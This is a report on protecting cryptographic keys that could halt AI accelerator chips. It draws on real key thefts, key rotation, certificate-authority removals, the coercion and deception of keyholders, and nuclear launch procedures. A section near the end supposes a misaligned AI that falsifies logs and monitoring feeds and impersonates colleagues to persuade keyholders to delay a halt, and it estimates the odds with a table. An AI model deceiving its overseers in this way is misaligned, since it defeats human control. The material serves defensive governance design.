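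Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. No automatic alert warned staff that a key was too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens let it open government and business accounts too.

The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June. It then investigated 46 possible explanations, including an insider and an attacker with a quantum computer, but nine months later it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

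A developer who had worked on the login system at Coupang, an online retailer that operates mainly in South Korea, left the company in November 2024 (Claims Journal, 2026). Coupang did not replace a signing key that the developer still had, and the developer used it to forge tokens from April to November 2025 (Particle's *Joint Probe Confirms Coupang Breach Exposed 33.6 Million Accounts*). Government investigators found that 33.67 million accounts had leaked, and an official called the breach a management failure, "not a sophisticated attack" (Nam, 2026, *Korean gov't confirms 33.67 mil. user records leaked in Coupang breach*).

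Coupang maintains in its *Update on the November 29 personal information incident* that the developer kept data from only about 3,000 accounts and later deleted it. In June 2026 South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company a record $409 million, according to Fortune (2026).

| Case | What the key could do | How the company kept it | Time unnoticed | What stopped its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
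| **Realtek and JMicron, 2010** | Sign Windows drivers | Unknown | Nearly five months for Realtek; unknown for JMicron | Revocation, but only for new signatures |
| **Nvidia, 2022** | Sign Windows drivers | Within intruders' reach, years after the certificates expired | Less than two weeks | Later revocation, and blocking by individual customers |
| **MSI, 2023** | Sign firmware | With its source code | A month or two | No complete remedy for fused keys |
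| **Microsoft, 2023** | Open almost any mailbox on its email service | Unknown, but two years past its planned retirement | A month of misuse; date of theft unknown | Microsoft cancelled the key |
| **PKfail, 2024** | Change which software a PC trusts at startup | Test keys shared among manufacturers | Up to 12 years | Updates that replaced the key |
| **Clevo, 2025** | Sign firmware | Unencrypted, in an update package | Unknown | No complete remedy for fused keys |
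| **Coupang, 2025** | Open customer accounts | Within developers' reach, with some keys on laptops | About seven months of misuse | Coupang closed the route in November |
| **OpenAI, 2026 (probably not stolen)** | Sign Mac apps | Available to an automated job | Ten days at most | A block on new approvals, with revocation to follow |
| **Keystone, 2026** | Make a counterfeit device look genuine | Undisclosed, but reachable through its website | Unknown | A new key, for new devices only |

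### Recurring causes

Hardware security modules would have kept signing keys out of MSI's source code and off a Coupang developer's laptop. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) repeats advice that computer makers should use such modules for platform keys. But a module protects a key only while it stays inside. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) reports that the certificate company eMudhra revoked eight more certificate authorities in November 2026, after a script exposed private keys in a computer's memory during a transfer between modules. Written rules give even weaker protection than modules. Coupang's key was on a developer's laptop even though, according to Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Data Leak of Around 33.67 Million Records*, the company already banned developers from keeping signing keys on their own computers.

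Old keys caused trouble at Microsoft, Nvidia and Coupang because systems kept accepting them. Microsoft was understandably reluctant to change its keys, since an earlier change had gone badly. The holders of an operating-licence key would have even more reason to be reluctant, because a failed change could stop every chip.

Sharing a key among many products makes each theft more damaging. Matrosov and Pagani found 154 different platform keys in Lenovo's firmware and only six in Acer's. They note that a few keys are easier to guard, but that each one puts more devices at risk. Petrie's proposal to give each batch of chips its own key involves the same trade-off. If a million chips were divided into 20 equal batches, one stolen key would affect 50,000 of them. But the batches would offer little protection if all 20 keys were kept in one place, because a single break-in can expose many keys,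 as it did at MSI, which lost at least 31.

Outsiders often noticed the problem first. The State Department detected Storm-0558's intrusion because it had paid Microsoft for extra logs and written its own alert for unusual access. Security researchers found the malware signed with Nvidia's certificates, the leaked MSI keys and PKfail. According to Sophos, Microsoft generally revokes a driver's certificate only after someone notices and reports malware signed with it.

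A forged halt order would be obvious because chips would stop, but a thief could give a forged operating licence directly to the chips' owner without contacting the authoriser, so it could go unnoticed for years. Inspectors could compare the licences a chip had used with the authoriser's records, but only if they could find the chip and it kept a reliable log.

### Who would want to steal a halt key

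A hostile state would gain most from forging a halt at the start of a war or during a crisis, when it could disable a rival's AI systems without attacking a data centre. A state that could not buy the chips itself would have little to lose. But using the key would reveal the theft, so the state would probably hold it unused for years. If the rightful keyholders also rarely used the key, the copy might go unnoticed.

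The Storm-0558 case suggests that some states have this patience. The Cyber Safety Review Board links the group to thefts of security secrets going back to 2009, and Microsoft believed the group limited its use of the stolen key to avoid detection.

An extortionist would need to show the victim that the key worked, perhaps by briefly stopping a few chips. The ransom could be large. At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour per chip, stopping a million chips would cost $72 million a day in lost rent, so the $4 million demanded from MSI would equal 80 minutes of a halt. A fused key would give the extortionist more leverage, because the victim could not replace it. But the victim would have less reason to pay, since nobody could prove that the extortionist had destroyed every copy. Limiting the length and frequency of halts would make the key less valuable to both kinds of thief.

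A forged licence is valuable every day, as long as the forgery stays secret. The buyer might be a smuggler, a company under orders to stop, or a state whose chips an international agreement had shut down. At the same rent, 10,000 accelerators would earn about $263 million a year, and a thief could sell licences to several owners. With Petrie's inputs, those 10,000 chips would need about 230 signatures a second, which one ordinary server could produce.

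The licence key is therefore more valuable to most thieves. It is also easier to steal, because it is in constant use. Its theft could do more harm too, since forged licences could keep a dangerous AI system running through the emergency that the halt was meant to end.

### What splitting the key would have prevented

Splitting the key would have helped most at Coupang. The developer who left could not have signed a token with only one share of a three-of-five key. The malicious program in OpenAI's signing job might have exposed only one share, but it could still have tried to get the other signers to approve something harmful.

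It is less certain that threshold signing would have protected Microsoft, because nobody knows how its key got out. There would have been no whole key to copy, but a company that signs tokens all day would have to automate its signers, and an intruder in its network might gain control of enough of them to forge a token. MSI would have gained little from splitting its keys if it had stored all the shares with its source code.

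Stuxnet's makers used keys from two separate companies, which is a reason to avoid a very small quorum. But they could choose any companies whose drivers Windows trusted, while someone who wanted a halt key would have to break into particular keyholders, who would know they were targets.

Requiring a quorum of keyholders to sign would not have prevented PKfail. If a factory fused a test key into accelerators by mistake, anyone with the matching private key could control those chips single-handedly, however carefully the keyholders guarded the real key. Auditors could catch this by taking finished chips from the production line and comparing their fused keys with the public key recorded at the key ceremony.

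Splitting the key also would not have fixed the flaw that let Microsoft's consumer key open government mailboxes. An AI chip would have a similar flaw if it accepted a firmware update signed with a key meant only for halt orders. Before the chips go on sale, testers should use each key to sign messages it is not meant to authorize, and check that the chips reject them.

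## Replacing a key or removing a keyholder

If someone steals a website's key, the owner can create a new one and get a certificate for it within minutes. Visitors' browsers need no change, because they trust the company that signed the certificate. But a chip with a single fused key will accept a thief's signatures for as long as it works, unless its designers planned for a replacement before manufacture.

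### Replacing a key on a chip

The simplest precaution is to give each chip spare keys. With four slots, it would work like this:

1. The factory writes four public keys into the chip. The keyholders use key 1 and lock the signing keys for the other three in separate vaults.
2. After a theft, the keyholders take out key 2 and sign an order retiring key 1.
3. The chip checks the order against the public key in slot 2, then blows a fuse beside slot 1. The fuse is a tiny electrical link that nobody can restore, so the chip ignores key 1 from then on.

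A key should only be able to retire lower-numbered slots. Otherwise a thief with key 1 could retire all the spares and leave the chip trusting only the stolen key. A thief with key 4, the last spare, could still retire all the other keys, so that spare needs the best protection. Keeping the spares apart also matters, as the MSI break-in shows.

Some of NXP's i.MX processors already have four key slots, and the device's maker can retire three of them. Retiring a key means blowing a fuse, which takes a burst of current. An accelerator's owner who wants a stolen key to keep working could try to interrupt that current, so the chip should check afterwards that the fuse has blown and refuse to work if it hasn't. Fuses also fit awkwardly with Petrie's design, which would need them either in each of thousands of security blocks or in one shared bank that an attacker could target.

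Alternatively, the chip could keep its list of trusted keys in firmware. To revoke a stolen key, the manufacturer issues a release without it, and a version counter stops the owner from reinstalling an older release. If the new release is number 8, the chip blows fuses until its counter reads 8, and then will not load release 7. With 32 fuses, the counter can go up 32 times.

A version counter doesn't help if the thief has the firmware key, because he can sign a release with any version number. If he chose the highest possible number, the chip would refuse every genuine release after it. The serial numbers on halt orders have the same weakness, so a chip should reject an order whose number is far above the last one it accepted.

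The two-level arrangement borrowed from DNSSEC makes replacement easier. If an operational key leaks, the root keyholders certify a new one and give the certificate a higher number. Once a chip has received that certificate, it rejects older ones. This method can replace every key except the root key, which is why the root key most needs spare slots.

### Chips that are offline

A chip that is offline when the keyholders revoke a key will continue to accept signatures made with that key. It may also accept the replacement key, depending on its design.

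| Remedy | Stolen key on an offline chip | New key on an offline chip |
|---|---|---|
| **Spare slots** | Works until the chip receives the retirement order | Works at once, because the public key is already there |
| **New firmware with a version counter** | Works until someone installs the new release | Fails until then |
| **New certificate from a higher key** | Works until the chip sees the new certificate or the old one expires | Works at once, because the certificate travels with the message |

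Under halt by order, the last column matters most, because a chip that doesn't recognise the new key will reject a genuine halt order. Under halt by lapse, the stolen key is the bigger problem, because an owner with a supply of forged licences would keep the chip offline so that it never receives the revocation.

Expiry dates solve this only if the chip has a clock its owner can't set back. The block could count licences instead. It could accept 180 licences under one certificate, which is 90 days' supply at Petrie's rate of two a day, and then require a newer certificate. A thief with only the operational key could not sign that certificate. The block would have to keep its count when the power is off, or else the owner could reset it by restarting the chip.

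### Changing the internet's root key

The DNSSEC root key is a useful test of how many devices miss a key change, because computers around the world store their own copies of the public key. Many update their copy automatically, accepting a new key once it has appeared in the root's records, signed by the current key, for 30 days. This works well for a planned change but would be risky after a theft, because the thief could sign a key of his own, and IANA would have only those 30 days to notice and revoke the stolen key.

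ICANN planned the first key change for 11 October 2017 but postponed it about two weeks beforehand, after seeing what ICANN (2018) later called "confusing signals" about whether computers were ready. Verisign supported the delay in a CircleID (2017) post, noting no urgent security reason to change the key. ICANN made the change a year late, on 11 October 2018. Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption and no sign that a significant number of users had lasting problems.

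The delay was sensible because nobody had stolen the key. If someone had stolen it, ICANN would have had to choose between leaving a stolen key in use and cutting off an unknown number of users.

The second change took place on schedule on 11 October 2026, 21 months after IANA began publishing the new key. According to JPRS, ICANN announced on 15 October that the change was complete but that it was assessing reports of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption, but it cited an administrator's report that some older mail servers could no longer look up signed domains, so emails got stuck.

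The closest parallel to a chip was a year-old ASUS router. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, found that the router's latest firmware, released on 31 August, still trusted only the old key. Reddit's main page loaded through the router, but its images did not. The hardware could have handled the new key, but ASUS had not supplied it. An accelerator that uses halt by order could fail in the same way, but its owner would see nothing wrong because the chip would keep running.

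IANA will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it on 22 March, according to its *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. It intends to change the key about every three years from now on, partly to keep software and procedures adaptable. Each new key will spend about two years on standby, so IANA could start using it early in an emergency.

Halt keyholders could switch to a spare key on a schedule. With four slots and a change every three years, the last key would come into use after nine years. But each planned change would use up a slot they might later need after a theft. Practising with operational keys avoids using up these slots.

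### Who can remove a keyholder

Keyholders may also need to remove one of their own, for example because a government has taken it over. When each keyholder signs separately, the chip can retire the removed keyholder's public key. If five of seven keyholders must sign and each has a 0.8 probability of being reached within an hour, retiring one lowers the chance of a quorum in that time from 85% to 66%. The others need either a replacement ready in a spare slot or a rule that lowers the quorum to four, which would raise the chance to 90%.

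With a threshold signature, the remaining keyholders can refresh their shares without the one who is leaving, and the chip needs no change. But the chip can't check whether they destroyed their old shares. If four of them kept theirs, the removed keyholder could still sign with them.

Deciding who should have the power to remove a keyholder is harder. The best evidence comes from certificate authorities, the companies that sign websites' certificates. Browser makers each keep a list of the authorities they trust, and they have removed several.

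In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue a false certificate for Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but did not warn the browser makers. In late August a Gmail user in Iran reported a suspicious certificate, and on 29 August Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that they would stop trusting DigiNotar's certificates.

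The Dutch government used DigiNotar for its own websites. Mozilla at first exempted the certificates those sites relied on, but ended the exemption within days, when the government lost confidence in the company. At the government's request, Microsoft held back its update in the Netherlands for a week. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September.

**Symantec (2017–18).** In March 2017 Google engineers proposed phasing out trust in Symantec's certificates because the company had failed to supervise partners that issued certificates on its behalf. Symantec was far larger than DigiNotar, with about 30% of valid certificates in 2015, so ending trust in it at once would have broken much of the web. Google settled on a timetable in July after months of public argument. Its Chrome browser rejected the older certificates from April 2018 and the rest from October 2018, 19 months after the first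 proposal. Mozilla delayed its last step until December because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still had Symantec certificates. By then Symantec had sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

On 27 June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, citing the company's years of failure to follow industry rules. Chrome's cut-off was 11 November and Mozilla's was 30 November. Both browsers continued to accept certificates issued before their cut-offs until those certificates expired, so no website stopped working immediately.

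The browser makers acted fastest when an attacker was already using false certificates and relatively few websites depended on the authority. They could be gentler with Entrust because nobody had stolen its keys. Halt keyholders can't use the Entrust method in every case, because a halt order signed with a stolen key does immediate damage whatever its date. They could use it to remove a keyholder who had become unreliable but not hostile, by announcing the removal months ahead.

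None of the three authorities could veto its own removal, because the list of trusted authorities was in the browser makers' software. They could only promise to improve, ask for more time or sell the business. A chipmaker would have the same power over the holders of a halt key if the list of keyholders were in firmware that only the chipmaker signed. It could then replace every keyholder with its own employees, so a carefully balanced quorum would offer little protection.

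Leaving removals to the keyholders has the opposite weakness. If a removal needs the same five of seven signatures as a halt, any three keyholders can block the removal of any one of them. A reasonable compromise is to let the root keyholders remove operational keyholders, provided that different people hold the two sets of keys. Removing a root keyholder could require agreement from both the chipmaker and most of the other root keyholders.

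Whoever can replace a key or remove a keyholder needs to know when something is wrong. DigiNotar kept quiet about its break-in, which gave the intruder more than a month, so keyholders should be required to report any break-in immediately, even if they believe they have contained it.

### When the algorithm fails

A key also needs replacing if someone finds a flaw in the signature scheme, because an attacker may then not need to break into any vault, however many people share the key. Several discoveries in late 2026 show that this risk is real.

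In September, researchers found a way to forge some RSA signatures without recovering the key. The method is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026). In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made it easier to forge signatures for 1,024-bit keys and to factor those keys, which reveals the private key. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

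Careful users have abandoned 1,024-bit keys, but only where the keys could be replaced. Verisign signed the DNS root's records with a 1,024-bit key until 2016, when it moved to a larger one. Nobody had to update their copy of the root key, a separate key that only had to certify the new one. A 1,024-bit key fused into a chip could not have been replaced.

A more serious warning came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, which suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key schemes such as RSA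 or elliptic curves. ECDSA and Ed25519 both use elliptic curves, so a chip designer would be unwise to assume that either is safe.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that keys built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. It advised buyers to give these keys priority because a wrong choice could mean replacing the hardware, according to Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*. New equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order has also moved the deadline for the federal government's whole transition to such algorithms from 2035 to 2030.

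An accelerator designed now would still be in use after that deadline. Based on Petrie and Aarne's estimates of how long new designs take and how long chips stay useful, a signature scheme chosen today would have to last until some time between 2030 and 2034, and longer if owners kept the chips for simpler jobs. ICANN plans to create its next root key in 2027 with ECDSA, which a quantum computer could break, but it can take more risk because it can change the key again three years later.

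The obvious choice for a chip is ML-DSA, but its long-term security is less certain than it was. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking some mathematical problems related to it. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break the standard. At the sizes NIST chose, it would take vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group still expects the attack to improve, and recommends using the highest security level a system can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making each scheme quick to replace.

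Combining schemes is the most useful of these recommendations for a halt key. A chip could require each halt order to have both an ML-DSA signature and a hash-based one. An attacker would have to break both schemes, and the rightful keyholders could keep signing even if one failed. The smallest signature in SLH-DSA, one of the standard hash-based schemes, is 7,856 bytes, which is negligible for an occasional halt order. Signing Petrie's two billion licences a day this way would add about 16 terabytes daily, so under halt by lapse, putting the second signature only on the certificates would make more sense.

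At least one spare slot should hold a key for a different signature scheme from the others. Four ECDSA keys protect against the theft of three, but one mathematical discovery could defeat all four. The chip also needs a circuit that can verify signatures made with the second scheme.

The NSA also advises buyers to choose systems with enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. On an accelerator, that could mean checking signatures with a small programmable processor instead of a fixed circuit, so that an update could add a signature scheme invented later. But whoever could sign that update could also make the chip accept any order, so the update key would need at least as much protection as the halt key.

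## Coercion and deception of keyholders

An attacker who can't steal a halt key may still be able to control the people who hold it. He could make them sign an order they should refuse, or keep them from signing one they should approve. If any five of seven keyholders can order a halt, he must control five to force a halt but only three to prevent one.

| Pressure | Forcing a halt | Preventing a halt | Who might notice |
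|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal order from the keyholder's own state** | The state orders five keyholders to sign. | The state forbids three to sign. | Everyone, unless the order is secret |
| **Threats or violence** | Attackers coerce five people. | Attackers detain three, or take their signing devices. | Families and police, perhaps within hours |
| **Bribery** | Someone pays five people to sign. | Someone pays three to refuse or stall. | Perhaps nobody |
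| **False information** | Five believe in an emergency that isn't happening, or misread what they are signing. | Three believe that nothing is wrong, or that they should wait. | Perhaps nobody until the harm is done |

Under halt by lapse these numbers swap, so pressure on three keyholders could stop every chip.

Bribery works better for preventing a halt than for forcing one, because a keyholder who takes money to refuse can claim that the evidence was unconvincing. A company that stood to lose $7.2 million in rent from a one-day halt, as in the earlier illustration, could pay three keyholders $2.4 million each for a day's delay and break even. Bribes can also buy information. In 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customers' records, including home addresses.

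### Kidnappings of cryptocurrency holders

The best evidence on violence against keyholders comes from "wrench attacks", in which criminals threaten or injure people to get their cryptocurrency. In January 2025 kidnappers took David Balland and his partner from their home in central France. Balland had co-founded Ledger, which makes devices that store cryptocurrency keys. The kidnappers cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom from another of the company's founders. Police freed both captives within days.

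The security company CertiK verified 72 physical attacks on cryptocurrency holders worldwide in 2025, 75% more than the year before, according to its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*. Kidnapping was the main method. By the middle of 2026, violent thieves had taken more than $30 million that year, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). The total was $107 million including failed attempts and recovered money. Both figures come from the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, which considers even the larger one an undercount.

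People who attack cryptocurrency investors increasingly target a relative or friend of the person who controls the money. Logos Press' *Crypto investor attacks surge as losses exceed $30 million in 2026* reports that such cases rose from almost none in 2021 to 30% of attacks worldwide by early 2026, and to more than 40% in France. Anyone protecting halt keyholders would have to protect their families too.

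Wrench attacks work because one frightened person can send money immediately and cannot get it back. A keyholder with one share of a halt key is much less useful to an attacker. To force a halt, a gang would have to control five keyholders at once, probably in several countries. Blocking a halt is easier, because the gang would only have to hold three keyholders captive and would not need their cooperation. Few criminals would have a reason to try either, but a hostile state might have the reason and the means.

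### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept much of its ether in a wallet that needed three signatures. On 21 February 2025 its chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. Half an hour later the finance chief phoned Zhou to say that all the ether was gone, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). The thieves took about $1.5 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea.

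The thieves did not steal a key or break the signature scheme. Instead, they changed the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the method:

1. The attackers took over the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied Bybit's signing software, and added their own code to its web page.
2. The code did nothing unusual until one of Bybit's signers used the wallet. It then saved a copy of the genuine transfer and substituted a different instruction.
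3. The signer's hardware wallet, a small device that holds a key, received the substitute and signed it.
4. The code put the genuine transfer back, with the signature for the false one attached, so the next signer probably saw nothing wrong on the page.
5. Once they had three signatures, the attackers submitted the false instruction. It replaced the program that controlled Bybit's wallet with one of their own, which they used to empty it.

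Zhou was the last to sign. The web address was genuine and the page showed the right destination, but he did not check the data on his hardware wallet, according to CertiK's account of a livestream he gave that day.

### What an independent check would have changed

Checking the instruction on the hardware wallet's screen might not have saved Bybit. Some models could not display it. Others would have shown long strings of characters and a code for the type of operation, which had changed from 0 to 1. Bybit had approved a similar operation with code 1 the month before, so even a careful signer might have accepted it. A separate screen would have helped much more if it had translated the instruction into plain words, such as "give control of this wallet to an unknown program".

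*What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) tested this kind of translation on 128 people. Those who saw plain-language explanations were better at identifying risky requests than those who used an ordinary wallet display. In an earlier test of 30 people using an ordinary display, 40% were willing to sign a phishing request and 43% were willing to sign a normal spending request. Trained keyholders should do better, but Bybit's signers were experienced and were still deceived.

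Rivas and his co-authors suggest two other remedies. Bybit could have used a simpler wallet program that allowed only ordinary transfers, which a device can display clearly. It could also have had a separate service check each transaction against the company's rules.

Both remedies would be easier to apply to halt orders, which need only a serial number, the chips to stop, and the length of the halt. Each keyholder's signing device could decode the exact message it is about to sign, show it on its own screen, and refuse anything that is not a halt order. The keyholder would then compare the screen with a copy of the order that arrived by another route.

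The second route matters because a compromised computer can defeat several checks at once. Four months before the Bybit theft, thieves took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lender, after someone posing as a former contractor sent a developer a malicious file. CertiK reports that neither the signers' reviews nor simulations of the transactions revealed the fraud. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) identifies the same pattern in a $230 million theft from the exchange WazirX in July 2024.

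In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, another exchange, without needing to fool human signers in the same way. According to Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, they compromised an engineer's computer through a fake job interview, gained access to the wallet tools, and made the first transfers through the company's own signing service. Binance lost time because it had to work out how to revoke access during the theft. Halt by lapse would have a similar weakness, because automated signers would renew the licences. Its operators should write and practise a revocation procedure beforehand, and have each signer check for itself which chips may receive licences.

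### An AI that deceives every keyholder

The people who robbed Bybit had to disguise one payment, while a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might have to deceive keyholders who were already investigating it. But under halt by order, it would only have to persuade three of the seven to wait for more evidence, which can sound like the responsible choice even to keyholders who are not convinced that the AI is safe.

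Keyholders would probably rely on logs and monitoring reports from the developer's computers as evidence. The AI might be able to alter these records, as human attackers already do. For example, the malware at Binance deleted its own activity logs (Deutscher, 2026, *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist*).

An AI could also impersonate keyholders' colleagues. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which the firm's finance chief and all the other staff were fakes. An AI with access to the keyholders' emails could learn how each of them writes and whom they trust.

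Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why milder measures might not stop a dangerous system: the developer refuses to act, the developer can't act, the system has turned its own logins and monitoring against its operators, or people can't agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. All four are very unlikely to happen together by chance, but a capable AI could cause each of them, so the combination is "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange".

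Adding keyholders doesn't help if they all rely on the same source. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of falsifying a monitoring feed, and the keyholders believe whatever the feed shows. If all seven use one feed, the AI has a 10% chance of preventing a halt, and it would have the same chance against 70 keyholders. Giving them separate feeds does help, as long as the AI's chance of falsifying each one is independent of the others:

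| Arrangement of sources | Chance that a needed halt fails | Chance of a false halt |
|---|---|---|
| **One source for all seven keyholders** | 10% | 10% |
| **Four sources, each serving one or two keyholders** | 5% | 0.4% |
| **A separate source for each keyholder** | 2.6% | 0.02% |

Giving keyholders separate sources of information protects much better against false alarms than against false reassurance, because forcing a halt is harder than preventing one. The benefit would be smaller if an AI that can falsify one source finds it easier to falsify the rest, as it may.

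In *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) similarly note that a quorum can approve a malicious payment request if every signer trusts the same compromised approval service. They therefore require every group able to sign to include an honest member who checks independently. With a five-of-seven quorum, three such members are enough to block a false halt order. But if the shared evidence falsely shows that no halt is needed, a halt requires five members who have learned the truth from another source.

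Under halt by lapse, if the keyholders approved each renewal themselves, persuading them to wait would work against the AI, because the chips would stop when their licences expired. But if automated signers renewed the licences by default, the chips would keep running until someone intervened, and the AI could again benefit from delay.

### Defences and their costs

**Different jurisdictions.** If no more than two of the seven keyholders are subject to the same government, no government can prevent a halt alone, and at least three would have to act together to force one. Spreading keyholders across jurisdictions also makes kidnapping and robbery harder to organise. It slows decisions, because keyholders must work across time zones and languages, and some may want to consult their governments first. It also weakens accountability, since an inquiry in one country could not compel all the keyholders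 to testify. It does not protect against deception if all the keyholders rely on the same feed.

**Secret membership.** Criminals often use public information to choose targets for wrench attacks, so hiding the keyholders' names would give some protection against violence and bribery. But the public could not tell whether the keyholders were independent or who had made a bad decision. A compromise is to publish the names of the institutions that hold shares and tell only an auditor who the individuals are. Secrecy would not have helped Bybit, because the attackers reached its signers through the software the signers used.

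Rotating the members has similar benefits, but training newcomers and handing over shares takes time. Rotation also failed to protect the trading platform Drift, which changed the membership of its security council a few days before the theft of April 2026. By the day before the theft, the attacker had regained access to two of the five signers, according to Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm.

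**Duress signals.** Some burglar alarms have a second code that turns off the siren but silently calls for help. A signing device could likewise accept a second PIN that secretly warned the coordinator. Its designers would have to decide whether the device should then produce a valid signature. A valid signature would hide the trick from a kidnapper, but would also give him one of the five he needs. An invalid one would be useless to him, but he would discover the trick if he tested it against the keyholder's public key.

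A keyholder whose captors keep him away from the device can't send a duress signal. If he had to check in regularly, a missed check-in could prompt the coordinator to call the police and a deputy, but each deputy is another person attackers could rob or bribe. In a real emergency, a tired keyholder might enter the duress PIN by mistake, and the coordinator would then discard a genuine signature. A keyholder who regretted signing could also claim later that he had acted under threat, though a tamper-resistant record of which PIN he used would help to settle the question. These measures don't help against deception, because a deceived keyholder doesn't know that anything is wrong.

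**Delays and expiry dates.** A delay between approval and action gives someone time to notice a fraud and cancel the action. Blockaid reports that Drift's new council had no such delay. Its signers' approvals also stayed valid indefinitely, whereas ordinary transactions on the same blockchain expire after about 90 seconds, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*. Keyholders' approvals of a halt should therefore expire quickly, perhaps within an hour. Delaying a halt would help a dangerous AI, so a delay makes more sense before a restart or the removal of a keyholder, although delaying a restart would prolong a needless halt.

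A limit on the length of each halt would contain the damage if every other check failed. Syed and colleagues used artificial payment requests to test a comparable limit on spending. When they deliberately corrupted the service that confirmed customers' wishes, false payments went through, but the limit still held. A limit on length would not help if deception prevented a necessary halt.

Keyholders could check the developer's logs against separate evidence: the electricity company's meter readings, traffic measurements from network operators, and reports from organisations under attack. This takes time, especially when the sources disagree. The keyholders could agree in advance that an unexplained contradiction justifies a short halt, but then anyone able to corrupt one source could cause halts on purpose.

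What a trusted person sees on site is the hardest evidence for an AI to fake. Each large data centre could have an inspector on call who can look at the machines, question the staff and read the meters. Travel could take hours, so keyholders also need a way to recognise each other remotely. At each key ceremony, they could exchange phone numbers and printed lists of single-use code words. Before acting on an urgent message, a keyholder would call back on the agreed number and ask for the next word. The call takes a few minutes, and someone should keep a record of it so that later investigators don't have to rely on the keyholders' word for what happened.

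## Nuclear launch authority and coded locks as a model

The American system for ordering nuclear strikes has to get a genuine order to distant crews within minutes and prevent anyone from sending a false one. A system for halting AI chips must meet the same two requirements. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through its chips, suggests that chips could be made to require signatures from several parties before starting a job, and cites the coded locks on nuclear weapons as a precedent. The paper calls this proposal speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases.

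The nuclear system is a good model for checking that an order is genuine but not for sharing a decision, because one person decides whether to launch.

### From warning to launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council policy, which the Defense Department reaffirmed in 2024.

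The procedure is fastest when the country appears to be under attack. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast about 15. The times below come from the Congressional Research Service, Bruce Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), and *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020). Blair was a missile launch officer before he became a scholar of nuclear command.

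1. Satellites or coastal radars detect the missiles, and officers assess whether the attack is real.
2. The president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders. The head of Strategic Command, which commands the nuclear forces, explains the options, sometimes in as little as 30 seconds.
3. The president decides, probably choosing from prepared plans. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of less than ten minutes for absorbing the information and deciding. Blair puts the decision at six minutes or less in some cases.
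4. An officer at the Pentagon reads out a challenge, and the president answers with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This takes a few seconds.
5. The Pentagon's command centre sends the crews a short message, which takes a couple of minutes. It names the war plan and the starting time, and contains one code that unlocks the weapons and another that shows the message is genuine.
6. The crews compare the second code with one in their safe, then launch. Land-based crews need between one and seven minutes, and submarine crews about 15 to 20.

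Blair reports that in exercises and real alarms over the previous decade, the second step, the call, often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command were on the line. Presidents have not always practised either. The National Security Archive's *Ivory Item* (2024) reports that Jimmy Carter was the first president to join a drill of this kind, in October 1977. Drills for a halt should include the people who would decide as well as the staff who would sign.

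The president's advisers can argue against a strike but cannot veto it. The crews always work in pairs, under the military's two-person rule, and check that the order is genuine, but they have no say in whether to strike. Members of the military must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal.

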